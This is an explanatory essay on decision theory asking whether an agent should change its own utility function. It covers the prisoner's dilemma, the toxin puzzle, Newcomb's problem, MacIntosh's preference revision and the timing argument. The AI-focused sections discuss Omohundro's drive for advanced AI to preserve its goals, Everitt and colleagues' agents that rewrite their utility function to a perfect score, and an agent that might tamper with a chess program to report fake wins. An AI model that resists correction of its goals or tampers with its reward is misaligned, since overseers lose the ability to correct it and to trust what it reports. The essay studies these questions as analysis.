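# Whether an Agent Should Change Its Own Utility Function, and How This Relates to Precommitment and One-Boxing

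## Preferences, utility functions and four problems where motives affect results

Someone who is visibly fond of money can find it hard to borrow any, because the lender notices and worries about repayment. A borrower who cared less about money would have got the loan and ended up with more money. *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (MacIntosh 1993) collects several everyday problems of this kind. For instance, some players would win more if they wanted less badly to win, and some people cannot earn a group's respect because the group can tell how much they want it. They get the irritating advice to "be different", which means having different values.

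Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a state, should choose given what it wants and believes. In its standard form, it takes the wants as fixed and works out which act would serve them best. In the loan case, though, the want itself is the obstacle. Should an agent ever change what it wants because it would then get more of what it currently wants? People who lower their ambitions may end up more content, but that is a gain by their later standards. The harder question is whether giving up a value can lead to a better result by the standard of that same value. Philosophers have debated this mostly through four puzzles: the prisoner's dilemma, the deterrence dilemma, the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem.

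### Preference, utility and expected utility

An agent prefers A to B if it wants A more than B, and is indifferent between them if it wants them equally. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, whereas many economists have used the word only as shorthand for patterns of behaviour. Treating preferences as mental states fits the loan case better, because the lender reacts to the borrower's state of mind before the borrower has done anything.

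Decision theorists usually require preferences to be complete, so that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, so that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferences meet these conditions and a few more technical ones, a utility function can represent them. It gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the gaps between the numbers show how strong the preferences are. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Utility measures preference rather than money or pleasure, so an agent who cares only about other people can have a utility function too.

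Outcomes are often uncertain, and this is where the numbers earn their keep. Suppose a climber rates reaching a summit at 10, a quiet day at home at 4, and a day wasted in a storm at 0. The forecast gives a 60% chance of clear weather. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

EU(climb) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

EU(stay at home) = 4

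The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she climbs.

### What counts as a change of values

An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. An instrumental preference is for something only because it helps to bring about something else. MacIntosh's example is a student who wants good grades in order to get into graduate school. If the school stopped looking at grades, a student with no other use for them would stop wanting them. A single preference can rest on both kinds of reason. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who values democracy in itself and also thinks it is the better system for fighting corruption.

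Value change means replacing intrinsic preferences, and so the utility function, with different ones. What looks like value change is often a change in beliefs or means. Suppose the climber stays at home on Saturday because the forecast has worsened to a 30% chance of clear weather, which lowers the expected utility of climbing to 3. She now prefers staying to climbing, but only because she has learned a fact, and her utilities of 10, 4 and 0 are unchanged. If she instead sets out by a different ridge because rocks have blocked the usual one, she has chosen a new means to the same summit.

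Or the first description of her options may have been too coarse. She loves climbing with friends and dislikes climbing alone, and this Saturday her friends are away. Once "summit with friends" and "summit alone" have separate numbers, the apparent change of taste disappears.

In a real value change, the numbers she assigns to outcomes change. Suppose she has come to love quiet Saturdays and now rates a day at home 7. With the same 60% forecast, route and friends, she stays in, because 7 is higher than the 6 for going out. An observer who saw only that she stayed at home could not tell whether her values had changed or the forecast was bad.

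Some economists have hoped to explain away every case like this one. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss the best-known attempt, by George Stigler and Gary Becker in 1977. Stigler and Becker held that people who gave up the fashions of one decade for those of the next had wanted social distinction all along, and only the clothes that conferred it had changed. If that strategy always worked, nobody would ever change their values, and the question of whether they should would not arise. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that one can often make such a story fit, but only by crediting people with more and more elaborate beliefs. They also point to causes, such as heroin, that act directly on the brain and so plausibly on the preferences it sustains. Even new information can change values without changing what someone believes about how to reach their goals. A sociable person who learns by letter of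 a death in the family, and loses all taste for company, has not discovered that company was a poor route to some further goal. This seems enough to show that values do change, though it doesn't settle whether an agent should ever change them on purpose.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers are one player's utilities, and the other player faces the same table.

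| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

Defecting gets a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The payoffs already include whatever sympathy each player has for the other, so urging them to be nicer doesn't solve the problem. A player who would rather cooperate with a cooperator has a different utility function and is therefore playing a different game.

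In the plain version, neither player knows anything about the other's motives. In the version that bears on value change, the other player has some insight into what one is like and will cooperate only with someone who is going to cooperate in return. MacIntosh puts the offer as "I'll cooperate with you when you want to cooperate with me". A player who wants to cooperate then gets 3, while a known defector gets 2, although a player who cheated such a partner at the last moment would still get 4.

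*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes another variant, which requires no insight into character, where an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin in a separate room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither twin can influence the other, but both know that they reason in the same way.

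### The deterrence dilemma

The philosopher Gregory Kavka introduced this case during the Cold War, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). A nuclear power, N, believes that only the threat of retaliation will reliably prevent an attack by its rival. N is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate. Bluffing is too risky, because the rival would probably find out through leaks or espionage. But if the rival attacked anyway, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians, hold back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to wipe out the human race.

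Kavka was interested in whether it could be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, recasts the case as one about rational choice by giving N a single relevant preference, that harm to everyone be as small as possible. N then ranks the outcomes like this:

1. no attack, and so no retaliation
2. an attack without retaliation
3. an attack followed by retaliation

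Before an attack, being ready to retaliate is the best way for N to secure its top outcome. After an attack, that outcome is no longer possible, and retaliating would only replace the second-best outcome with the third-best. A rival who understands N's preferences can work this out, and so has little reason to fear retaliation.

Kavka thought that few real situations would meet all his conditions, because bluffing would generally be a promising option. But he also noted that writers on nuclear strategy often insisted on a real intention to retaliate. If they were right, the balance of terror might have been one of those few situations.

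### The toxin puzzle

Five years later, *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) presented a case with no enemy and no moral stakes. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the person intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner detects whether the person has that intention. The person doesn't have to drink the toxin to be paid. The money will be in the bank, or not, hours before the time for drinking, and the person is free to change their mind after receiving it.

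Most people would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But the payment depends on whether they intend at midnight to drink the toxin, and by the afternoon, when they would drink it, that has already been settled. Drinking it then would only make them sick. Someone who foresees this at midnight and plans to take the million without drinking the toxin does not intend to drink it, and so does not get paid.

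Kavka rules out the obvious ways around this. The person may not sign a contract that gives all their assets to a hated political party if they don't drink, hire a hitman to enforce the plan, undergo hypnosis, or arrange to forget the relevant facts. Forcing oneself to say "I will drink that toxin" doesn't help either. Kavka holds that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, and here all the reasons are for having the intention rather than for drinking.

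In MacIntosh's version of the offer, the billionaire pays for *wanting* to drink the toxin, not for intending to. Getting from one to the other requires the extra premise that a rational agent can intend only what it prefers to do. Anyone who accepts this premise will think the agent must change its preference to get the million, while those who reject it can look for a way to intend to drink the toxin while still disliking the act.

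### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised this problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. Nozick restated it in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes for a person. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being has predicted that the person will take only the second box, and nothing if it has predicted that the person will take both or decide at random. The person chooses after the being has filled the second box or left it empty.

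| | Prediction: second box only | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the second box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. Yet people who take both almost always leave with $1,000, while people who take only the second almost always leave with $1 million. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed cheating or attacked the set-up. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been correct 99% of the time.

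A change in an agent's values can influence the prediction only if it happens before the prediction is made. MacIntosh therefore uses a version, which he credits to the philosopher David Gauthier, in which the agent can alter its character before the predictor examines it.

### What the four problems share

In each case someone responds to the agent's motives, or predicts from them, before the agent acts.

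| Problem | What pays | Who detects it | What acting on it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Wanting to cooperate with cooperators | The other player | Getting 3 when defecting would bring 4 |
| Deterrence dilemma | Being ready to retaliate | The potential attacker | Vast further harm, if deterrence fails |
| Toxin puzzle | Intending to drink | The brain scanner | A day of illness |
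| Newcomb's problem | Being set to take one box | The predictor | Leaving $1,000 behind |

Kavka says that intentions can have "autonomous effects", which do not depend on anyone carrying out the intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* accordingly lists the toxin puzzle among "autonomous benefit cases", in which an agent gains by forming an intention but gains nothing by acting on it.

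The four problems are not perfectly alike. A deterrent intention that works is never carried out, while the cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma does have to cooperate. Newcomb's predictor, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, pays according to the choice it foresees, whatever the reasoning or motive behind it, and the agent's motives matter only as clues to that choice. MacIntosh nonetheless proposes changing one's preferences as the remedy for all four. A rival remedy, where the rules allow it, is precommitment, which means removing or penalising the tempting option in advance while keeping one's values the same.

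Some philosophers think that an agent can do well in at least some of these problems without changing its values, if it reasons about its choice in the right way. Three theories of how to reason matter most here. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory tells it to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Functional decision theory tells it to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in the mind of a twin or a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares defended it in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

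All three decision theories take the agent's utility function as given and disagree about how the agent should use it to choose an act. An agent that switched from causal to functional decision theory might start declining the $1,000 box in Newcomb's problem, but it would value money exactly as much as before.

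## Why an agent would normally keep its utility function

Suppose the climber could take a pill that would make her fond of quiet Saturdays, raising the value of a day at home from 4 to 7. She would then stay home instead of climbing for an expected 6. But she has to decide about the pill with the preferences she has now, and by those a day at home is worth only 4, so taking the pill would leave her 2 worse off. The 7 can't be compared with the 6 because it is measured on the scale of the person she would become.

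### The argument for goal preservation

Much of the writing on this comes from computer science, because a program that can edit its own code could face the climber's choice. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it proves that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. In 2009 he concluded that the same rule covers the utility function. According to the Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence*, the machine can replace that function only after proving that the replacement is useful by the current function's standard.

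Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made a broader claim. Advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and one of these is a drive to keep their goals. The reasoning doesn't depend on the agent being a machine:

1. An agent decides whether to change its utility function by using the one it has now.
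2. If it makes the change, its later self will choose by the new function.
3. A later self with other aims will usually do less for the present aims than a later self that still has them.
4. By the present function, then, the change is usually a loss.
5. An agent that foresees the loss will not make the change.

Step 3 has a short proof behind it. Let U be the function the agent has and V the one it might adopt. A self that keeps U will choose the act that is best by U, which we can call a. A self that has V will choose the act that is best by V, which we can call b. Then

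EU(b), measured by U ≤ EU(a), measured by U

because a is by definition the best available act by U. The two sides are equal only if b happens to be as good as a by the old standard. The proof takes for granted that both selves have the same acts open to them, with the same likely results.

This argument doesn't require the agent to be attached to its own goals. The climber, for example, need not value her love of climbing for its own sake. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classes goal preservation as an instrumental goal, one that agents with very different final goals would share because it helps with nearly all of them. Even adding a goal can interfere with the goals an agent already has. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, describes a chess-playing robot that would resist a change making it want to play checkers as well, because it would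 then spend some of its time on checkers and play less chess.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues that an agent would never choose to alter its utility function if it cared only about maximising that function and was intelligent enough to predict which of its actions would alter it. Many agents don't meet both conditions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to reach a more cautious conclusion. Even if an agent's intrinsic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve those desires, though this bias allows for exceptions.

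### Gandhi and the pill

The usual illustration is that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. One of his final goals is never to kill anyone, so he refuses, because he knows that if he wanted to kill people he would probably kill some. He might be pleased with the pill after taking it, since he would be doing what he then wanted, but he doesn't count that future satisfaction when he decides whether to take it.

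*Instrumental convergence* adds that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, and that their goals can be inconsistent or unknown even to them. So the pill case is a poor guide to how people behave, but it shows what follows for someone who has a definite aim and understands what the pill would do to it.

Gandhi's refusal is harder to defend if the change is small and somebody pays him to make it. Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines that Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that reduces his opposition to murder by 1%. The resulting 99%-Gandhi might act almost exactly like the original, and the money could do a lot for the causes he cares about, so taking the pill seems a good bargain by his present values.

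Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming at most 5% more murderous than he already is. The original Gandhi takes five pills, meaning to stop at 95%. But 95%-Gandhi has slightly different values, and he is comfortable with 90%, which the original would have rejected, so he takes five more. The 90% version is comfortable with 85%, and so on, until Gandhi is very rich and is killing everyone he sees in Delhi.

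Each Gandhi judged his next five pills correctly by the values he had at the time. But each batch changed those values, so by the twentieth batch nobody with the original values was left to object. When each decision changes the person who makes the next one, the original person may object to the final result even though every step was acceptable to whoever took it.

The original Gandhi planned to stop at 95%, but if he can foresee all this, he knows that 95%-Gandhi will keep going. Taking five pills would in practice mean taking a hundred, so he should refuse the first. Alexander finds this odd too, because Gandhi would be turning down a nearly free million dollars. He suggests that Gandhi set up a "fence" by picking a point on the slope and precommitting to stop there. The fence has to hold against 95%-Gandhi, who will want to go further. Gandhi might manage this by leaving the remaining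 pills with a friend who will refuse to hand them over. A private promise would work only if 95%-Gandhi still cared enough about keeping it.

With a fence in place, Gandhi has a reason, by his current values, to accept a small change in them. The reason is the money, which he gets only by changing.

### A formal model of agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, the agent acts at each step and the environment returns a "percept", which is what the agent then observes. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of any utility function for the next step. Each step gives the agent a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so a unit of utility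 k steps away counts as γᵏ now.

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of such an agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present function but predicts its later actions as if no rewrite could affect them. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function but correctly predicts that a rewrite will change how it acts.

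| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | What it does about rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | The function it will have then | Its present plan | Seeks an easily satisfied function |
| **Ignorant** | Its present function | Its present plan | Is indifferent, so may rewrite by accident |
| **Realistic** | Its present function | The plan of its rewritten self | Avoids any rewrite that would make it act worse |

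Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward after each move. Because of a bug, it can type a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens on the board. To see how each kind of agent would assess the command, suppose that playing well brings 0.5 per move on average and playing without caring brings 0.1. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, so that a steady utility of x per move adds up to x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x.

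The hedonistic agent expects 5 if it keeps playing chess and 10 if it types the command, because its future self would then score every position as perfect, so it types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for any hedonistic agent, no plan beats switching to a utility function that is always at its maximum. They warn that, in the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep enjoying its score.

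The ignorant agent assigns both options a value of 5, because it judges by chess results and assumes it will play just as well after the command as before. It has no motive to type the command or to avoid it, so it might damage itself without wanting to.

The realistic agent expects 5 without the command and only 1 with it, because it predicts that a self with a guaranteed score of 1 would stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function alone. The general theorem is that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally by its original utility function, every later version of itself that it creates will also choose optimally by that function. To prove this by contradiction, suppose the agent installed a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. Every percept has some chance of occurring, so this successor would have a lower expected value than one that always acted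 optimally. An agent that chooses optimally would therefore have installed the better successor.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well according to their original utility function, because realistic agents are defined as agents that do so. The theorem still allows a realistic agent to rewrite itself to run faster, or even to install a different utility function, as long as its later choices are just as good according to the old one. The chess agent might also tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, which would change what the agent observes but not its utility function.

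The model usefully separates two questions that people often confuse when they ask whether changing one's values could make one better off. Someone who lowers their ambitions and ends up more content is better off by the hedonistic agent's standard. The question about the climber's pill, or Gandhi's, is whether the change is better by the realistic agent's standard, and it usually isn't.

### Small errors

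Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that never makes a poor choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent is only nearly perfect. They considered an agent whose choices may each fall short of the best by some small amount ε, and worked out how much value it could have lost, in the worst case, by step t:

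loss at step t = ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved from then on. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts the future. An agent that tolerates losses of 0.01, as measured today, can accept a rewrite that will ruin all its choices from seventy steps on, because even losing everything from that point amounts to less than 0.01 after discounting.

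Other imperfections are much less dangerous. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is slightly wrong, by up to 0.01 at each step, the worst loss is 0.2 and doesn't grow with time. The same goes for slightly mistaken beliefs about the environment. Such an agent sees no gain in changing itself into something worse by its own standards, so its mistakes don't accumulate. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every slightly careless agent will drift this far. Still, the result for careless agents supports the worry behind Gandhi's hundred pills. Gandhi went wrong because he didn't look past the next batch, but an agent that looks all the way ahead can also go badly wrong if it tolerates small losses at each step.

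### What happens if the world responds to the change

Everitt and colleagues also assume that an agent's percepts depend on what it does in the world and not on how it has rewritten itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals have some integrity. Tětek and colleagues likewise state as a premise that self-modifications have no direct effect on the environment. For the prisoner's dilemma and related problems, this assumption matters more than the assumption of perfect choice.

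The assumption that an agent's utility function affects the world only through its actions seems reasonable for a chess program, because the opponent responds to the program's moves, whatever the reasons for them. But it rules out the brain scanner in the toxin puzzle, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and anyone else who responds to what an agent wants before the agent has acted on it.

The proof by Everitt and colleagues assumes that a better and a worse successor will receive each percept with the same probability. Without this assumption, the proof fails. If the environment responds differently to the two successors, the one that makes worse choices may face a situation so much more favorable that it still does better overall.

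In a prisoner's dilemma where the players have insight into each other's motives, an agent that wants only its own payoff can do better by changing its utility function. It gets 2 if it keeps that function, but 3, by the same function, if it visibly comes to want to cooperate with cooperators. The goal-preservation argument is right that the new values make the agent's own choice worse by that measure, since it cooperates with a cooperator for 3 when its old self would have defected for 4. But the change also leads the other player to cooperate instead of defect, which is worth 2 to a defector and outweighs the loss of 1.

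A realistic agent, which judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts its later behaviour, would therefore make the change if it could. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent will preserve its goals if it anticipates the effects of its rewrites and judges them by its current utility function. Strictly, any reward for the rewrite itself must also not exceed the loss from the rewritten agent's later choices.

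Omohundro recognized such exceptions. *Rational agents have universal drives* mentions a system so poor that it might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that would rather accept new utilities preserving some of its original goals than be destroyed. The paper treats these situations as rare and artificial. They may be rare for a program whose code nobody else can read, but people who are bad at hiding what they want, like the borrower whose love of money puts off lenders, probably face them more often.

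### The timing argument

The exceptions so far leave intact the claim that an agent makes a mistake by its own standards if it gives up its goal when nobody responds to the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The goal-preservation argument relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to work whatever the agent's ends are. But they argue that means-rationality requires an agent to take the means only to goals it has. Before the change, the agent can do everything its goal requires at the time, and once it has dropped the goal, the goal no longer requires anything of it. They conclude that the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

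The paper claims that it is not irrational for an agent to give up a goal, but it doesn't predict that agents will do so. In discussing the paper, Southan has granted that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it normally makes the agent more likely to achieve it.

In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, a woman called Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she has no interest in the wall and does something else. According to the timing argument, Marian has done nothing irrational, because she painted on the first day, as her goal required, and no longer had that goal on the second.

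The critic replies that this argument is about the wrong day, because Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that point she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses the button, so she is rejecting a necessary means to her end.

*An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out a requirement, formulated by the philosopher John Broome, that we can use to check this. Roughly, if you intend an end at some time, and you believe at that time that the end depends on a certain means and that the means depends on your intending it then, rationality requires you to intend the means at that time. Every part of the requirement concerns the same moment. At the last minute on the first day when Marian can press the button, she intends that the wall be blue. She believes that it won't be unless she presses, and that she won't press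 unless she intends to at that minute. So if she doesn't intend to press, she is irrational at that minute, whatever she wants the next day.

Many philosophers read requirements like Broome's as having "wide scope", which means that they forbid a combination of attitudes without specifying which one to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that someone who intends an end but not the means can then comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. So if Marian stopped caring about the wall when she passed up the button, she would not violate the requirement. This version of the case seems to suit the timing argument best, though the encyclopedia also reports the objection that these ways of complying are not equally rational. In the case as described, however, Marian keeps her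 goal all evening while passing up the means to it.

Southan and colleagues call this reply the "delay objection". They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. In that case, they say, the agent fails to achieve the goal only after it has stopped having it, so it never fails at a goal it has.

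This reason covers far more than the exception it is meant to support. Suppose a father wants his children to inherit his house and knows that they won't unless he signs a will, but he never gets round to signing it. His plan fails only after his death, when he no longer has any goals, so, like Marian, he never fails at a goal he has. Yet it would be strange to conclude that his neglect wasn't a lapse in means-rationality. The obvious explanation is that he failed to take the means while he had the end, and that explanation fits Marian equally well.

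The dispute rests on a disagreement about what it means to satisfy a goal. If Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, an unpainted wall fails to meet it whether or not she still cares. If all that matters is that she never fails at a goal she has at the time, dropping a goal is as good as achieving it. An agent that counted only such failures would be indifferent between keeping its goal and losing it, since it would have no failures either way. The hedonistic agent, by contrast, prefers goals that are easy to satisfy, and the ignorant agent is indifferent only because it mispredicts its own behaviour. But a utility function, in the ordinary sense, ranks outcomes such as blue and unpainted walls, so an agent that maximises one has a reason to press the button before it loses the goal. Whether a preference can still be satisfied once nobody has it is a separate question.

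The timing argument also assumes that someone who is not irrational at any moment is not irrational at all, which some philosophers reject. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment within it. For example, a person who means to write a book may reasonably do something else each day and end up with no book. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she is not irrational at any moment during them.

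Southan and colleagues have a fair point about Gandhi. He presumably believes that killing is wrong, and that belief could give him a reason to refuse the pill apart from any means-end reasoning. That may explain some of the case's appeal. Southan has made a similar point with an altruist, an egoist and a machine that wants to destroy buildings, doubting that any of them must protect its goal merely because it has it. The climber's pill is a better test because how she spends her Saturdays is not a moral question. When she decides whether to take it, she still prefers a 60% chance of the summit to a day at home. If she took it for nothing in return, she would give up an option she currently values at 6 for one she values at 4.

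## The argument that changing one's values can serve them

By her current values, the climber would lose 2 by taking the pill. If a sponsor gave her something she now values at 3 for taking it, she would gain 1 overall. Between 1991 and 1993, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh used bargains of this kind to argue that any agent in such a position is rationally required to change its values, and that acting on the new ones afterwards is also rational.

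### From rational choices to rational preferences

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, starts from the standard theory of choice. The argument has six steps:

1. A choice is rational only if it maximises expected utility by the preferences one has when making it.
2. Having a preference can affect what happens, apart from anything one does about it, because other agents may respond to it.
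3. So an agent can sometimes do best by its present preferences if it is set to make a later choice that those preferences would oppose.
4. If it still had its present preferences when the time came, that choice would be irrational, by step 1.
5. The agent can therefore make the choice rationally only if it has come to prefer it by then.
6. So it should change its preferences now, because that is the best move by its present ones, and later act on the new ones.

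The agent never acts against what it wants at the time. It maximises according to its old preferences when it replaces them, and according to its new preferences when it acts afterwards.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Gauthier, for example, rejects this step because he thinks an agent can keep its preferences and still rationally follow a disposition to act against them. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, defends it by considering how people justify their actions. People can say that they did what they wanted to do, or that it was a way to get something they wanted. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma while still preferring, all things considered, to defect can say neither. MacIntosh thinks that such a person has at best been caused to cooperate and has no conclusive reason to do so. Anyone who finds this view of reasons too narrow can reject step 1, keep steps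 2 and 3, and look for a different way to be set to make the later choice.

The argument leads to a test for preferences. A set of preferences P is rational to hold only if no other set would, if held, do more to bring about what P ranks highest. MacIntosh calls a set that passes this test "self-maximizing". Most preferences pass, because people who want something usually try to get it. In ordinary cases, therefore, MacIntosh agrees with Omohundro that keeping one's goals helps to achieve them.

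A preference can pass this test without any deeper justification. Someone born with a love of chocolate may reasonably keep it unless a different taste would get them more chocolate. The test also applies to all of an agent's preferences together. If an agent most wants to stay true to its present self, changing would defeat its strongest preference, so by this test it should stay the same.

### Five marbles

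In MacIntosh's simplest example, a collector owns no marbles and wants as many as possible of someone else's. The owner is tired of defending them and offers the collector five if he comes to want exactly five, because he would then pass up chances to steal more and the owner could relax. If the collector declines, he gets none.

The collector wants as many marbles as possible, so he prefers five to none. That desire therefore gives him a reason to replace it with a desire for exactly five. He will also end up content, because he will have the number he then wants, but the argument doesn't depend on his contentment.

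If contentment did count, the collector could more easily ignore the offer, come to want no marbles, and be perfectly satisfied at once. *Preference's Progress* takes up this objection in the setting of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player might simply learn to love whatever is sure to happen. MacIntosh replies that utility numbers only record what an agent wants and how strongly, and that utility is not itself something agents want more of. A change therefore has to bring about more of what the agent originally wanted. Coming to want no marbles brings the collector no marbles when nobody is offering anything for the change. The hedonistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described makes the mistake of pursuing utility itself when it rewrites its utility function to give a perfect score.

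MacIntosh also accepts a stranger bargain, in which the collector gets five marbles only if he comes to hate marbles, but that case has its own problems.

### A fourth kind of reason for a preference

People usually recognise three kinds of reason for preferring something:

- It is objectively good.
- It has a feature one already values for itself. A lover of Fellini's films learns that tonight's film is by Fellini, and so wants to see it.
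- It helps to bring about something one already wants, as good grades help a student get into graduate school.

MacIntosh adds a fourth, that *preferring* the thing would help bring about something one already wants. The collector at first doesn't see five marbles as better than six. His reason for coming to want exactly five is that wanting exactly five will get him five.

The collector has to want exactly five marbles for its own sake. If he wanted five only as a means of getting marbles, he would go back to stealing once he had them, and an owner who foresaw this would keep the marbles. MacIntosh therefore separates the reason for acquiring a preference from what one likes about its object once one has it, so that one can acquire an intrinsic preference for an instrumental reason.

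The same distinction explains why the new preference survives when circumstances change. A nuclear power that wanted to retaliate only as a means of preventing harm would stop wanting to once it was attacked, because the means would have failed. That reason doesn't apply to a power that has come to want retaliation for its own sake. Kavka, among others, had doubts about whether anyone can acquire a preference in this way.

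### What a change is worth

We can write the test as a comparison. Let U be the agent's current utility function, V the one it might adopt, and C the cost of changing. The agent should change if

E(U, having V) − C > E(U, keeping U)

where E(U, having V) is the expected value, measured by U, of being an agent with V.

To see where a gain could come from, imagine an agent that others treat as if it had V, but that still acts as U recommends. Let M be the expected value, by U, of being in that position. Then

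- gain from others' responses = M − E(U, keeping U)
- loss from one's own later acts = M − E(U, having V)
- net value of changing = gain − loss − C

Suppose the owner hands over five marbles and stops keeping watch, and a collector who was still greedy could then steal three more, so M is 8. The gain is 8 − 0 = 8, and the loss is 8 − 5 = 3, because the collector with the new preference would not steal those three. The net value is 5 − C. If there were ten marbles to steal, the gain and the loss would each be seven higher, and the net value would be the same.

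MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational agent's preferences would change as soon as it saw the advantage, so C would be zero. Other agents might have to take a pill, undergo hypnosis or conditioning, or spend time with different people. MacIntosh counts the expense and discomfort of any such process against the change. If the expense and discomfort of becoming content with five marbles would outweigh the value of five marbles to the collector, he should stay greedy.

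The argument for goal preservation addresses only the loss, which it shows is never below zero for an agent that chooses perfectly. This rules out a net benefit from changing values if the gain is zero, as it is when nobody responds to the change, but not otherwise.

Omohundro treated such exceptions as rare, but some work in economics suggests they are common among agents who interact. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, showed that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's real payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player by changing how opponents play. A player with distorted payoffs pursues something slightly different from what actually benefits it, like an agent that has U but acts on V.

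A market with two firms shows how this can happen. Suppose the price of a product is 12 minus the total number of units the firms sell, and production costs nothing. If both owners want only profit, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the first owner comes to value each sale at 3 on top of the money it brings in. The rival knows this, expects the first firm to sell more, and cuts back to 3 units. The first firm sells 6 units at a price of 3 and earns 18.

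An owner who wanted only profit would have answered the rival's 3 units with 4.5 and earned 20.25. So the rival's cut in output is worth 4.25, and the owner's overselling costs 2.25. A smaller change in values makes the gain larger relative to the loss. If the owner values each sale at an extra e, the gain is roughly 4e/3 and the loss is e²/4. When e is small, the loss is much smaller than the gain, because selling slightly more than the ideal number barely reduces profit. But if e is above 6, the firm earns less than the 16 it would have earned without the change.

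| Change | Gain from others' responses | Loss from one's own later acts | Net, before the cost of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The climber takes the pill for nothing | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| The collector comes to want exactly five marbles | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| A player in a prisoner's dilemma comes to want to cooperate with cooperators | 2 | 1 | 1 |
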